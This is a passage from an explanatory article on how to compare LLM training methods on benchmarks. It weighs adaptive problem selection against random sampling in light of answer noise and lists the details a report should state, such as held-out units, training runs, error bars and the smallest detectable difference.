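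Wang doubts that selecting problems can work well when answer noise is high. If a model solves a problem on one attempt and misses it on the next, a few answers are weak evidence about either the model or the problem, and researchers may discard a good problem because of bad luck. Earlier methods that model difficulty had also disappointed. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed that two of them made scores fluctuate more, and attributed this to the methods giving every model the same problems.

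The two positions are fairly easy to reconcile. Five of the six benchmarks in the adaptive tests are multiple-choice, and evaluators usually score these by taking the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, which leaves little answer noise. Wang's objection is stronger when models write out long solutions, because the adaptive procedure would then favor problems that a model solves about half the time, where a single answer is noisiest. Such a problem may still be the best use of one attempt, but researchers would need many such attempts to separate two similar methods.

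Adaptive selection is also untested for comparing post-training methods. Hofmann and colleagues left post-trained models out of both their difficulty estimates and their tests, although they expect the approach to be useful for such models. Adaptive selection assumes that a single number describes a model's ability on a benchmark. A training method that improves geometry but harms algebra would violate that assumption, and the estimated difference would depend on which problems the procedure chose. The method also needs results from many earlier models, so it cannot be used on newly written families. Problems that none of those models solved appear equally hard, and the difficulty estimates need updating as models improve.

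A random sample of several hundred problems is therefore safer for comparing two training methods. A selected subset is more useful for frequent, rough checks during training.

### What a report should state

Readers can judge a comparison only if they know what the researchers held out and what they repeated. The table lists these details, with examples from a hypothetical study that uses the design above.

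| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit held out, and how the researchers chose it | whole puzzle families, 16 drawn at random from a list of 80 |
| Instances per family | 200 |
| Attempts | one by each model at each instance |
| Training runs | eight per method, each with a new seed and the full training procedure |
| What the error bar contains | variation between families, instances, answers and training runs |
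| Smallest detectable difference | 5 points, with 80% power at the 5% level |
| Assumptions behind that figure | spreads of 1.5 points between runs and 5 between families, variance of 0.25 per instance |

For a benchmark such as AIME, the unit is a single problem, so the number of problems replaces the two rows about families and instances. A report that mentions "seeds" should specify whether they are evaluation or training seeds.

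The smallest detectable difference is most useful to report when it is large. With six held-out families and three runs per method, it is about 9 points under the assumptions above, after a small-sample correction. A reader who knows this will not take a nonsignificant gain of 4 points as evidence that the method failed.

Publishing every model's score on every instance, along with each instance's family, also helps. Wang could measure the noise in so many benchmarks only because their maintainers had released results for individual problems. With the same data from a comparison of training methods, other researchers can recalculate the error bar for any claim that interests them and use the measured spreads to plan their own studies.
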